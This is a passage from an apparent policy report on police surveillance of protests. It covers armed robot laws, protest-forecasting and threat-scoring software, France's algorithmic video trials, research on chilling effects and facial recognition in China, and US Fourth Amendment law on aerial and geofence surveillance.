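Of the five decisions, only New York's removed a robot from use, and it included no rule against bringing the robot back. None of the five banned filming with a robot. That may be sensible, since a bomb robot needs a camera to be useful and police have better ways to film a crowd. But a city with a well-known "killer robot ban" may have no rule against using a robot to record demonstrators. San Francisco's list of permitted situations protects demonstrators from such filming more than its ban does, as long as nobody interprets a term like "criminal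 apprehensions" to cover a whole march.

### State laws on armed robots

Few state laws deal with armed police robots on the ground. California's AB 481 requires police to seek approval but lets local politicians decide whether to grant it, as San Francisco's two votes showed.

Massachusetts lawmakers have considered going further with An Act to Ensure the Responsible Use of Advanced Robotic Technologies, first filed in 2023. As filed, the bill would ban making, selling or operating robots and drones with mounted weapons, with exceptions that include military work. Police would need a warrant to send a robot onto private property whenever an officer would need one to enter. Boston Dynamics supports the bill, which, according to FHS Post, would be the first of its kind in the country if it passes. It did not pass in the 2023–24 session.

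The bill would probably have little direct effect on ICE, because states have limited power to regulate federal agents. But it could apply to a company that makes and sells robots in Massachusetts, making the company's own ban on weapons legally binding. It wouldn't stop the sales of unarmed Spots that people protested in Boston.

In 2021, New York City council member Ben Kallos introduced a bill to ban the police from using armed robots. The council never passed it, so only the mayor and the police had to agree to Digidog's return in 2023.

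Several states restrict weapons on police drones. North Dakota barred police in 2015 from arming drones with lethal weapons, but the law does not cover tear gas, rubber bullets or Tasers because lawmakers removed a broader ban from the bill. Police use tear gas and rubber bullets to break up crowds, so the law may still let them use a drone to tear-gas a demonstration.

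## Can software predict unrest or identify people who pose a threat?

Software can forecast many protests days before newspapers report them, largely because organisers announce them in public. It is much less clear whether software can predict which protests will turn violent, and there is hardly any public evidence that it can identify dangerous people from their online posts. All three tasks are called prediction, but they use different information and give police different results.

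| Job | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast a protest | Public calls to protest, news, social media, economic data, past protests | A date, a place and a probability |
| Forecast violence | The same data, plus records of which earlier protests turned violent | A label or probability for one protest |
| Score a person or post | Someone's words, location and online contacts | A flag, a score or a place in an analyst's feed |

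A wrong forecast of a protest costs a police force some overtime. A wrong score can bring officers to somebody's door.

### Forecasting that people will protest

The best-documented system is EMBERS, which a team led by Virginia Tech built with money from IARPA, the body that funds research for US intelligence agencies. From November 2012 it emailed IARPA about 40 forecasts a day for ten Latin American countries. Each forecast gave a date, a city, the group likely to protest, its grievance, whether the protest would be violent, and a probability (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014, *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*).

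EMBERS combined five models. One searched news sites, blogs, tweets and Facebook event pages for phrases such as "plan to strike" with a future date in the same sentence, and ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets. Another used exchange rates, counts of protest-related words, and traffic on Tor, a network that hides its users' location. A third started from a few words such as "protest" and "march" and learned new ones from the tweets that contained them. A fourth modeled how topics spread between Twitter users, and a simple fifth model assumed that recent kinds of protest would recur. Another program then removed duplicate forecasts and held back weak ones.

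MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, scored the forecasts every month against a list of protests that its analysts compiled from newspapers. In the results published in 2014, 69% of forecasts matched a listed protest (the precision), and the forecasts covered 82% of the listed protests (the recall), with an average lead time of 8.9 days. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports 87% precision, 79% recall and a lead time of 9.8 days after three years. IARPA had asked for 80% precision, 80% recall and a lead time of seven days.

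Those are good results, and the builders did not score their own forecasts, but the scoring rules were generous. Lead time was measured to the day a newspaper reported the protest, so a forecast could count even if it came after the protest had happened. Under the basic rules, a forecast also matched a protest anywhere in the same country if the predicted and actual dates were within a week of each other. Naming the wrong city lowered a separate quality score but didn't make the forecast a miss.

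Much of the system's success at forecasting came from finding announcements of protests. In June 2013, when millions of Brazilians protested over bus fares and then over corruption, about 68% of the alerts came from the model that looked for calls to protest. When the team removed social media from the data, recall (the share of actual events the system predicted) fell by a third, but the average lead time grew by 30%, because calls to protest often appear in the traditional media. A police force that only wants to know when the next big march is can therefore learn a lot without monitoring everyone's social media posts.

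EMBERS was worst at predicting when protests would start. It predicted the growth of the Brazilian protests but missed their outbreak. Muthiah and colleagues point out that the anger behind such an outbreak may be well known, while nobody can say which event will set it off. Other misses had technical causes. Before around a million Brazilians protested in March 2015, the EMBERS team had switched to new date-reading software and translated its Portuguese rules from Spanish, and the translation worked badly. In Mexico, protesters chose 1 December 2014, the anniversary of the president's swearing-in, and wrote it as #1Dmx. EMBERS predicted a national protest that day but couldn't recognize the hashtag as a date, and it failed to predict the protest's scale or which cities would be involved.

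A current language model would probably understand #1Dmx, and researchers have started to use such models for forecasting. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026) tests a system for forecasting roadblocks in Bolivia and describes a wider shift towards hybrids, in which statistical models handle the regular patterns and language software works on what they leave unexplained. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) compares models that forecast only from what they learned in training with models that can also consult recent data. Recent data matters because a model's built-in knowledge stops when its training ends, so it doesn't include this week's call to march. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) examines how that built-in knowledge varies between conflict zones. The last two papers deal with armed conflict, so they are indirect evidence about marches.

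### Why violence is harder to forecast

EMBERS forecast violence, but it is almost impossible to tell from its published scores how accurate those forecasts were. The quality score had a maximum of four points, and a third of a point was for correctly predicting whether a protest would be violent. A forecast right about everything except violence would score about 3.67, above the average of 3.4 that EMBERS reached after three years. Neither paper gives a separate accuracy figure for violence.

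One published alert forecast a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014. It drew on a news article from the day before, and three people had already died in the protests on 12 February. Forecasting more violence during a violent month is useful but fairly easy. It would be harder and more valuable to forecast which peaceful-looking march will turn violent.

The main obstacle is that few demonstrations turn violent. Suppose police want to assess 1,000 demonstrations, of which ten will turn violent, a slightly higher rate than ACLED's count of the American "No Kings" protests in March 2026 suggests. If the software flags 80% of the violent demonstrations and 10% of the peaceful ones, it will flag eight violent demonstrations and 99 peaceful ones, so about 7% of its warnings will be right.

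Software with the same two rates would give more reliable warnings if it predicted whether a city will see any protest on a given day. If protests happened on 500 of 1,000 days, the software would correctly flag 400 of them and wrongly flag 50 quiet days, so 89% of its warnings would be right. That share is higher only because protests of any kind are much more common than violent ones.

For at least half of the violence warnings to be right, the software could wrongly flag no more than eight of the 990 peaceful demonstrations, or under 1%. Better models might achieve this, but they have few violent demonstrations to learn from. The No Kings count of more than 2,400 demonstrations included at most a couple of dozen that weren't peaceful. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide for buyers, because a program that labeled every demonstration peaceful would be 99% accurate in this example.

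The harm from false warnings depends on how police respond to them. Keeping a few vans around the corner from 99 peaceful marches does little harm. Searching the marchers or banning the marches would punish thousands of people because of a forecast, and if heavy policing angers a crowd, the forecast may help cause the violence it predicted.

False alarms are a bigger problem when software tries to identify dangerous individuals. Suppose five people in a march of 20,000 intend to attack someone, and software catches 80% of such people but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag four attackers and about 200 harmless marchers. European Union law now bans some individual risk scoring.

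### Reading posts for threats

Public records contain few examples of police giving protesters a formal score. More often, software chooses which posts an analyst sees, and the analyst decides which ones matter.

Geofeedia, a Chicago company founded in 2011, sold a tool that showed clients the social media posts from a chosen place, such as a square during a rally. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2016), Twitter gave the company a searchable database of public tweets, and Instagram supplied public photographs with their location if users had tagged it. In September 2016 the ACLU of California published records showing that police across the state were quickly buying such software to monitor activists. Common Dreams (2016) reported that Geofeedia's marketing material described unions and activist groups as "overt threats". The label was not based on any test of their behaviour.

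Baltimore is the most detailed case. Protests and riots broke out there in April 2015 after the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man whom police had fatally injured in custody. The Brennan Center (2021) cites records obtained by the Baltimore Sun under Maryland's public information law, which show that city police used Geofeedia to monitor protests and other activity protected by the First Amendment. The separate Baltimore County force had renewed its Geofeedia contract a week before the unrest. During the unrest, a Geofeedia employee passed data to a county detective, who relayed it in real time, according to the Baltimore Fishbowl, a local news site.

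The more dramatic claims rest on a promotional "case study" by Geofeedia. According to Technical.ly, a technology news site, the company wrote that police had run facial recognition on social media photographs and arrested people with outstanding warrants "directly from the crowd". It also wrote that police had noticed chatter about pupils planning to walk out of school and join a protest, and had "intercepted the kids" carrying backpacks full of rocks, bottles and fenceposts. CBS News' *ACLU* quotes David Rocah, an ACLU lawyer, on the face matching: "If that's true, that's appalling and terrifying."

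Even if the story about the pupils is accurate, it describes only one success. The posts were about leaving class to attend a protest, which many teenagers do peacefully. Geofeedia did not publish how many other pupils police stopped that week, or how many had nothing dangerous in their bags, so nobody can work out how often the warnings were right.

Facebook, which owns Instagram, and Twitter cut off Geofeedia's access after the ACLU published further findings in October 2016, according to Fortune (2016). Geofeedia had more than 500 clients at the time. The decision hurt Geofeedia, but the posts were still public and demand for them continued. In 2020, police were getting posts about the George Floyd protests from Dataminr, despite Twitter's rules.

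Agencies now buy software that sorts posts with AI instead of just placing them on a map. The clearest current example is the Zignal Labs feed that ICE bought. With the older tools, an officer had to choose a place or a keyword. An AI feed can bring up posts that nobody thought to search for, which makes it harder for an outsider to find out why police were reading about a vigil. Buyers mostly have to rely on the seller's claims about how well such feeds separate threats from jokes, song lyrics and angry politics.

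Released records are much better evidence of how widely police monitor people than of how often police are wrong. In the Los Angeles, Boston and Texas cases described earlier, police gathered material on lawful events without first needing to suspect anyone of a crime. London's police count the false alerts from their face-scanning cameras, and a force could do the same for posts by recording what each one led to. Boston's police cannot do this because they have no central audit trail.

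### Software that watches the crowd

France has tested a narrower kind of tool. Its software analyses live video and alerts an operator to problems such as dangerous crowding or an abandoned bag, without identifying anyone. It doesn't forecast anything, though police hope it will help them spot trouble early. A law of May 2023 allowed the experiment in preparation for the 2024 Paris Olympics, but only for securing sporting, recreational or cultural events, so it didn't cover political demonstrations.

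Paris police, the SNCF railway, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes took part in the trial. The official assessment is the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The committee advises caution with its figures, which come from the operators, who counted in different ways.

| Event | Alerts, and share that were false | Committee's view |
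|---|---|---|
| Entering a closed area | SNCF: 893, 26%; RATP: 1,546, 21% | Broadly satisfactory |
| Moving the wrong way | Paris police: 21, none | Broadly satisfactory |
| Crowd too dense | Paris police: 401, 10%; RATP: 346, 12% | Broadly satisfactory |
| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police: 2, none | Uncertain, too few cases |
| Abandoned object | SNCF: 629, 67%; RATP: 193, 78% | Very uneven |
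| Firearm | Tested only in Cannes, many false | Uneven, better in later tests |
| Fire | Paris police: 7, 43% | Very poor |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Paris police dropped it after early trials | Very poor |

Software in Cannes mistook a kerb for a fallen person and a man scratching his nose for a gunman. More seriously, the abandoned-object detector sometimes flagged people who were sitting still, particularly homeless people.

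Correct alerts were not always useful. RATP counted 305 correct density alerts during the Olympics and judged one operationally relevant. During the Cannes film festival, the system raised 37,194 alarms. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required an officer to go and look. Officers in Cannes also responded to one weapon alert at a Christmas market and found a blunt katana won at a fairground stall. Paris police credited the software with one intervention, which involved an intruder at a rowing and canoeing venue.

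Nobody knows how much the software missed, because the operators rarely checked its output against everything that had happened. The committee wanted staff to stage incidents, such as leaving a bag unattended or starting a small fire, to see whether the software detected them.

The committee still called the operational value limited but real. It attributed the small number of interventions partly to the huge police presence at the Games, and found the software more useful where officers were scarce, such as on a large uninhabited island beside the rowing venue. This suggests the software would be less useful at announced marches, which also have police all along them. The crowd-movement detector has a more basic problem. SNCF found that it could mistake a group of people walking calmly in the same direction, as marchers do, for a sudden surge.

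A report by the French Sénat concluded that the results were too limited to justify either making the system permanent or dropping it, and favoured a longer trial. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck out one extension because it had nothing to do with the transport bill that carried it, as the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a submission to the Council. Parliament extended the experiment to 2027 in a later law. *Amendement N° CL3*, proposed by the Socialist deputies Allemand, Vicot and colleagues (2025), would have limited the experiment to the days of the 2030 Winter Olympics, but the committee examining the bill rejected it.

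The present rules come from a security law known as RIPOST, most of which the Constitutional Council upheld on 14 August 2026, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that article 50 extends the experiment to 2030 and lets police use the software around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. Each authorisation can last three months and be renewed while the threat persists. A ministerial order will list the kinds of place, but it had not appeared by early September. The group campaigns against the technology but quotes the law's wording on this point.

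The change matters for demonstrators because the rule now depends on the place rather than the type of event. Marches tend to pass stations, ministries and famous squares, some of which are likely candidates for the list. In June 2026 left-wing deputies proposed an explicit ban on using the software at political, union or protest gatherings, but their amendment lapsed in committee (Bernalicis, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2026, *Amendement N°CL458*).

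## Does surveillance keep people from demonstrating, and does it help the police?

Surveillance probably keeps some people away from demonstrations, but nobody has measured how many. The best experiments, from China and Kazakhstan, record what people say, not whether they attend demonstrations. The evidence that surveillance helps police at demonstrations is no stronger. Police forces publish arrest counts, but no controlled study appears to have tested whether drones, robots or facial recognition make a demonstration safer.

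### What would count as evidence

A good test of whether surveillance deters people from demonstrating, known as the chilling effect, would truthfully tell one of two similar groups that police will scan faces at a march, then compare how many people from each group go. Most claims rest on weaker evidence, because people who stay at home leave no record of their reasons. Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023), in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, quote the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who points out that if courts accept people's word that surveillance silenced them, anyone can claim a chilling effect, but that proof of what people would otherwise have done often can't exist. They argue that this uncertainty favours surveillance, since agencies can describe successful operations while the harm stays vague.

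Judging whether a surveillance tool helps the police also requires comparing similar demonstrations with and without it, on outcomes such as injuries, officer hours, wrongful arrests and convictions. An arrest count doesn't show how many of the same people officers would have caught without the tool, or what they could have done with the same money.

### Do people say they would stay away?

Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, came closest to a proper experiment on protest. In March 2019, 539 students at two Chinese universities filled in paper questionnaires about an imagined dispute. The university had forced students out of a new dormitory into a worse one and refused to refund the difference, and students were organising a complaint to the education ministry. Some respondents then read that the university was monitoring the students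 digitally, some that it was using informers, and the rest that it did not know who was taking part.

Among 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading about surveillance, digital monitoring lowered willingness to join a demonstration by 0.28 points on a four-point scale, where the average was 2.3. It also lowered their estimate of how many others in their hall would join by 15.8 percentage points, from an average of 43.7%.

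The protest in Xu's experiment was an online complaint, not a march. Xu warned every student about interrogation and a recorded demerit, and told the comparison group that the university could not identify them. The experiment therefore measures what happens when people who expect punishment lose their anonymity. A marcher in London already knows that the street is full of cameras and probably doesn't expect punishment for marching, so hearing about a police drone could affect her much less. The effect could still be large for someone with more to lose, such as an immigrant without secure status.

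Stated willingness to demonstrate is a weak guide to attendance, because many people who say they will march stay at home due to work or second thoughts. If surveillance mostly puts off people who wouldn't have come anyway, turnout hardly falls. *Free-Riding for Future* (2021) measured the gap between intention and attendance by asking the same people before a climate strike on 20 September 2019 whether they planned to go, and afterwards whether they had. Nobody seems to have used this method to study the effect of surveillance.

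The climate study also complicates Xu's explanation. Xu concluded that surveillance worked mainly by making students expect a small turnout, but the experiment randomised only the surveillance, so something else could have shaped both their expectations and their willingness to protest. The climate researchers found that attendance was a "strategic substitute", meaning that people who expected a bigger crowd were less likely to go. By that logic, expecting a smaller crowd should bring some people out. Both findings could be right, because a large crowd protects people who fear punishment, while climate strikers who don't fear it can leave protesting to others.

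Other experiments test surveillance's effect on speech instead of protest. Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023 and reminded a random group of them about government surveillance. That group was about three percentage points less likely to answer sensitive questions. Promising privacy to another group made no difference. Skipping a question is real behaviour, so it is better evidence than a stated intention, but people give up less by skipping a question than by skipping a march. They may also have already assumed most of what was in the reminder.

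The deterrent effect of surveillance may not last. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two Chinese pilot surveillance projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. New surveillance made people more compliant, but the effect shrank as they got used to it and reconsidered the risk of disobeying. A poll taken in the week a city announces facial recognition cameras could therefore overstate how much they will deter people from marching in the long term.

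Evidence from democracies is mostly about opinions. In late 2022, Karpa and Michael Rochlitz asked 1,000 Americans about a government system that would combine facial recognition, video and databases. About 41% approved when told that it could identify people at an "unauthorized political protest", according to Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*. Approval was 33% among people under 30 and 51% among those over 60. The researchers didn't ask whether anyone would stop protesting.

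### What activists describe, and what search records show

Interviews can show how people change their behaviour under surveillance, but not how many do. Murray and colleagues interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, including opposition politicians, journalists and human rights defenders. All of them had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. They described censoring themselves, avoiding people they thought the state was watching, and losing trust in colleagues who might be informers. One Zimbabwean organiser had given up on big demonstrations and held small ones with trusted friends instead. A Ugandan said that activists could no longer organise by phone.

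These are extreme cases. The researchers chose people who believed they were under surveillance, had no comparison group, and worked in countries where activists can face arrest, torture or disappearance. Much of the damage came from human informers, which makes it hard to say what cameras or software added. But the interviews show why counting protesters can miss the harm, since a movement can keep its regular marchers while losing its ability to recruit new ones. *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023), a companion study of Zimbabwe, describes a range of effects, with people often adapting their activism without giving it up.

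Murray and colleagues see a milder effect in Britain, citing 2020 research by Gilmore and colleagues on police filming at protests against fracking, a method of extracting gas. One interviewee said local people who felt strongly about the issue were "too scared to get involved". Landowners who had let protesters camp withdrew their permission after police contacted them. In New York, a Brooklyn imam said some people had stopped coming to pray because of a police camera outside the mosque, according to ASIS International, a security professionals' association. American plaintiffs have also told courts they gave up protesting.

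In a 2014 study discussed by Murray and colleagues, Marthews and Tucker found that people searched online less for terms that might look suspicious after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by US intelligence agencies in 2013. Search records capture behaviour that people may not admit to in interviews. But reading about a sensitive subject is private, whereas people often march to be seen. The studies support the general idea that awareness of surveillance changes behaviour, but they provide little evidence about demonstrations.

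Campaigners sometimes claim more than this evidence supports. Before London's first protest deployment of live facial recognition, Big Brother Watch predicted that it would "put many people off expressing their views". That may be true, but neither the group nor the police appear to have surveyed people who stayed away. In the Tech Policy Press article *Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects for Disabled Protestors*, advocates concede that there may not yet be extensive evidence of the effects on protesters. They worry that new software can identify people wearing masks, which some disabled people need in crowds.

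### When surveillance brings people out

Surveillance can also provoke protest. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, a study of formerly classified files from Communist Poland, found that communities exposed to secret police officers were more likely to organise protests, though they committed less sabotage. To rule out the possibility that the secret police went where people were already rebellious, the researchers used the assignment of Catholic "spy priests", which affected how closely the police watched a community but, they argue, had nothing to do with how rebellious it was.

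Interviews and archives suggested widespread anger and a wish to show one's true loyalties in public. The difference between protest and sabotage makes sense, because a saboteur needs secrecy and a protester doesn't. But this case involved officers and informers whom people hated. Xu found that students lost far more trust in one another when they read about informers than when they read about digital monitoring, so software may provoke less anger.

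### "AI-tocracy" and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether facial recognition suppresses unrest in China. It covers 9,267 unrest events between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database that uses software to read news reports. It compares these events with government contracts showing when the police and other security bodies in each prefecture, the level of government below the province, bought from facial recognition companies.

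When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, security agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. To test whether unrest caused the increase, the economists used only the part of unrest they could predict from the weather combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

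It is harder to show that the purchases then reduced unrest. Police buy most where trouble is common, so a simple comparison would make facial recognition look like a cause of protests. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether prefectures that already owned more of it reacted less to weather that usually brings people out. In simplified form, their model is:

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather) + other factors

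Here AI is the stock of facial recognition contracts up to the previous quarter, and weather is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. If c is negative, more AI weakens the weather's effect. The other factors include lasting differences between prefectures and nationwide changes in a given quarter. The weather's effect in the table is calculated from the main estimates.

| What the prefecture had bought | Effect of protest-prone weather, average stock | Same weather, stock one standard deviation higher | Reduction |
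|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition for security agencies | 0.92 | 0.69 | 25% |
| The same, combined with surveillance cameras | 0.91 | 0.34 | 62% |
| Facial recognition for other public bodies | 0.94 | 0.89 | 5%, which could be chance |

Cameras alone made no difference. The last row is a check on whether AI purchases were only a sign of a rich or well-run local government. If they were, facial recognition in hospitals and schools should also have predicted less unrest, and it didn't. Past unrest didn't change the weather's effect, and the main result held when the economists accounted for police hiring.

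The design still has a gap because purchases of police AI, unlike the weather, aren't random. A prefecture that buys police AI may also put more pressure on organisers or send out more informers, and no check on hospital software would detect that. This could affect the results, since Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes* reports that more human surveillance agents made Chinese citizens' complaints less likely to turn into unrest, while more cameras did not.

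The estimated 25% reduction is also imprecise, with a range from about zero to about half, and it applies only to surges in unrest. In average weather, more police AI is associated with almost no difference in unrest, and more AI and cameras together are associated with more unrest, probably because police buy equipment for troubled places. The study therefore doesn't show how much unrest the technology prevented in total. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, but the results were similar for each kind.

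*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper presented in August 2026, supports the main finding and suggests an explanation for it. It matched 136,330 Chinese protests with cameras that software had detected in 8.2 million street photographs. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras without facial recognition had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. They reduced protests only within about 200 metres, and some protests may have moved a street or two away. The researchers think facial recognition works mainly by letting the authorities find organisers before a protest grows. Their city-level result is a correlation, so it doesn't fill the gap in "AI-tocracy".

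Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that digital surveillance lets a dictatorship identify its opponents and repress them individually instead of buying off the whole population. If the effect depends on police visiting organisers at home, surveillance is unlikely to reduce protest as much in cities where police don't do that. The punishment can be milder than prison, though. If American observers of immigration agents did lose their airport privileges because of a face scan, as some allege, that would be a mild version of the same mechanism.

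*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that such systems are unlikely to work as well as rulers hope, because a frightened population gives the software censored and evasive data and because false positives are politically damaging. The objection about data is much stronger against software that predicts dissent from people's posts than against software that matches faces.

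### What police can show

London's police have the best published figures on live facial recognition. According to a motion reproduced in the London Assembly's *Mayor should gauge London boroughs' support for live facial recognition*, the system has led to more than 2,100 arrests. Neither that total nor the low false alert rate shows that the cameras have reduced crime in London.

In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (February 2026), Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, argued that without cost figures nobody can prove that live facial recognition cameras do more for public safety than police could do by other means. The officers who staffed the cameras might have made as many arrests by visiting wanted people's last known addresses. Police could test this by randomly choosing which of several similar districts get the cameras first.

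Facial recognition finds few suspects in crowds. South Wales Police scanned more than 50,000 faces at mass gatherings in 2019 and identified nine people for arrest, or about one in 5,500, according to *Power and Protest*, a book chapter on facial recognition and assembly. British Transport Police admitted that a six-month trial at railway stations had caught no serious offenders, according to Jaffer's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout*, though the force said it had deliberately limited the search to very serious offences. Scanning could still be useful if a single arrest prevented a stabbing, but no force has shown that this happened at a demonstration.

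The case is stronger for searches after a riot. British police identified 127 suspects with retrospective facial recognition after the disorder of August 2024, and software probably finds a face faster than an officer looking through custody photographs. But the count doesn't show how many of the suspects a public appeal or a local officer would have identified anyway, or how many were convicted. Police could answer much of this by publishing how they first identified each suspect and how each case ended.

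There is better evidence that cameras reduce ordinary crime. *Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, by Feng, Ma and colleagues, found that crime fell faster between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, especially crime in public view. To separate cause from effect, they used the number of camera manufacturers a city already had, which made cameras more common there regardless of its crime rate. Cameras might also reduce looting or assaults at the edge of a march, but nobody seems to have tested this. A city that already has cameras would gain less from adding more.

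The best independent assessment of police drones is *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (UC Berkeley Criminal Law & Justice Center, 2026), written for Berkeley's police oversight board. The review found no support in peer-reviewed research or other cities' records for claims that first-responder drones save staff, improve safety or calm confrontations. Part of its evidence comes from San Francisco's clearance rates, the share of crimes that police solve. After the drones arrived, the average yearly improvement in these rates grew by 0.6 percentage points for robbery, assault and burglary, where police used drones heavily, and by 5.9 points for rape, arson and larceny, where they used few or none.

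Nearly all of the second figure comes from arson, where the clearance rate jumped from 9.2% to 27.1%. Without arson, the comparison group did worse by 0.9 points, and the crimes with drones had the better result. The reviewers call the comparison descriptive, not causal, so it can't show whether drones worked.

Savings in staff are just as uncertain. "AI-tocracy" found that Chinese police hired fewer people a year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. According to the Berkeley review, police in Chula Vista, California, tried to run their drone programme on their existing salary budget, but the council eventually approved $1.5 million a year for it. No published study appears to compare injuries at similar demonstrations with and without a drone, or to test whether facial recognition leads to fewer wrongful arrests after protests than the memories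 of eyewitnesses and officers do.

### What a city can learn before it decides

The evidence is more useful for choosing between kinds of surveillance than for predicting turnout. In China, cameras did little to reduce protest across a city unless police could also identify people. A city worried about discouraging protest should therefore consider face searches and how data is stored and shared at least as carefully as whether cameras are visible. The British fracking protests are a reason to consider visible filming too.

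A city can't run a large enough trial to find out whether a tool prevents violence at demonstrations. If 1% of demonstrations turn violent and drones halve that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 demonstrations with drones and 4,700 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That total of about 9,400 is far more than the few thousand "No Kings" protests held across the United States on 28 March 2026.

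The Berkeley reviewers advised the city to reject the drone proposal and to prohibit flights over assemblies whatever else it decided. If the council went ahead, they wanted a 12-month pilot limited to emergencies, with an ordinance setting the thresholds for success before the first flight. They suggested measuring response times, compliance with warrants, how flights were distributed across neighbourhoods, and cost compared with alternatives.

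A city that allows surveillance at marches could also measure its effect on attendance. If 30% of likely marchers normally go, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25% by comparing about 1,250 people who had received an accurate notice of the planned surveillance with 1,250 who had not. Hong Kong researchers paid students about $25 each to answer a survey a week before a march in 2016, according to *Choosing The Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation* (2022). At that rate, surveying 2,500 people before and after a march would cost about $125,000 in payments. By comparison, Berkeley's police expected to spend $277,000 a year leasing first-responder drones and radar.

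## What does United States law allow?

American police can watch and film a march from the street or the air without a warrant. The law is uncertain once officers identify the people they filmed, keep the results or act on them. The Supreme Court has never decided whether using facial recognition on a demonstrator counts as a search under the Constitution.

People who object to this surveillance can challenge it in court on two main grounds. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a warrant from a judge before they search. The First Amendment protects speech and assembly, and forbids officials to punish people for either.

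### From a garden fence to a dot on a map

The Fourth Amendment applies when police intrude on something that a person reasonably expects to keep private. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police in Santa Clara couldn't see over a man's two fences, so they flew over his garden in a small plane at 1,000 feet and spotted marijuana. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone flying over could have seen the plants. It reached the same result in 1989 for a helicopter at 400 feet.

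Marchers have a weak privacy claim because they are in a public street and mostly want people to see them. An hour of drone video over a march is therefore almost certainly not a search under the Fourth Amendment. Pointing a thermal camera at homes along the route could be a search, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that scanning a house for heat is one.

The U.S. Supreme Court has been more protective of privacy when technology lets police reconstruct where someone has been. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police had searched a robbery suspect by obtaining seven days of records showing which cell towers his phone had used. But the Court said its decision was narrow and did not call into question conventional tools such as security cameras.

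A federal appeals court applied *Carpenter* to aircraft three years later. In 2020, Baltimore police hired a company to photograph about 90% of the city from planes, once a second, for up to 12 hours a day. Each person appeared as a dot. The company kept the pictures for 45 days, so analysts could start at a shooting and follow the dots backwards and forwards in time. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the court held that using these images without a warrant was unconstitutional, because they let police work out the whole of people's movements.

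The court found that Baltimore's camera surveillance was a search even though the cameras couldn't show faces. Police drones can show faces, but their use is harder to challenge because they usually fly for only an hour or two over a few streets. Among the known protest flights, the closest match to Baltimore is the Predator operation over Los Angeles in June 2025, when border agency drones flew in relays for days. The comparison would be close if analysts used stored video to follow marchers home. However, the Baltimore ruling binds federal courts in only five states, not including California.

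### When two hours of tracking became a search

On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining location data can be a search even if the data covers only a few hours. Until then, police could argue that a few hours of data were too little to count.

The case began with the robbery of a Virginia credit union in 2019. Police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to list the phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users. Officers picked nine, received two hours of movements for each, and then asked for three names, one of which was Okello Chatrie's.

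The government argued that two hours of movements revealed little about anyone's life. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that the Fourth Amendment applies however little information police obtain. She added that a short time window is no real limit when police can choose, with hindsight, which hours to look at. Her examples of places police could examine this way included a protest march and a political rally. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that police would now need a warrant for any phone location data held by a company, "however brief the duration" (quoted in Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*).

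Under the ruling, police will normally need a warrant to get a company to list the phones at a march. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause to believe that the data contain evidence of a crime, so wanting to know who attended isn't enough. Emergencies remain an exception.

The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), nobody yet knows whether police can write a valid geofence warrant. Writing a valid one for a march would be harder. If 20,000 people stood inside that 150-metre circle and a third of them had Location History switched on, the first list would contain about 6,700 users instead of 19. A judge would have to decide whether a crime such as breaking a window justified collecting data on all of them.

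That exact search is no longer possible because Google moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025. Other apps still collect locations, and NC Criminal Law gives Starbucks as an example. Kagan's opinion concerned data that police had demanded from a company, and it didn't settle whether an agency conducts a search when it buys similar data from a broker.

### Does the ruling reach drones and faces?

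*Chatrie* gives less protection to people filmed by a drone. Kagan distinguished the case from *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which officers followed a car with a radio beeper, partly because that car had stayed on public roads in plain view. A phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices, while a drone over a march films people who are in the open. Police can therefore still rely on the older cases when they film a march. Their legal position is weaker if they store the video and later use it to trace where particular marchers came from and where they went.

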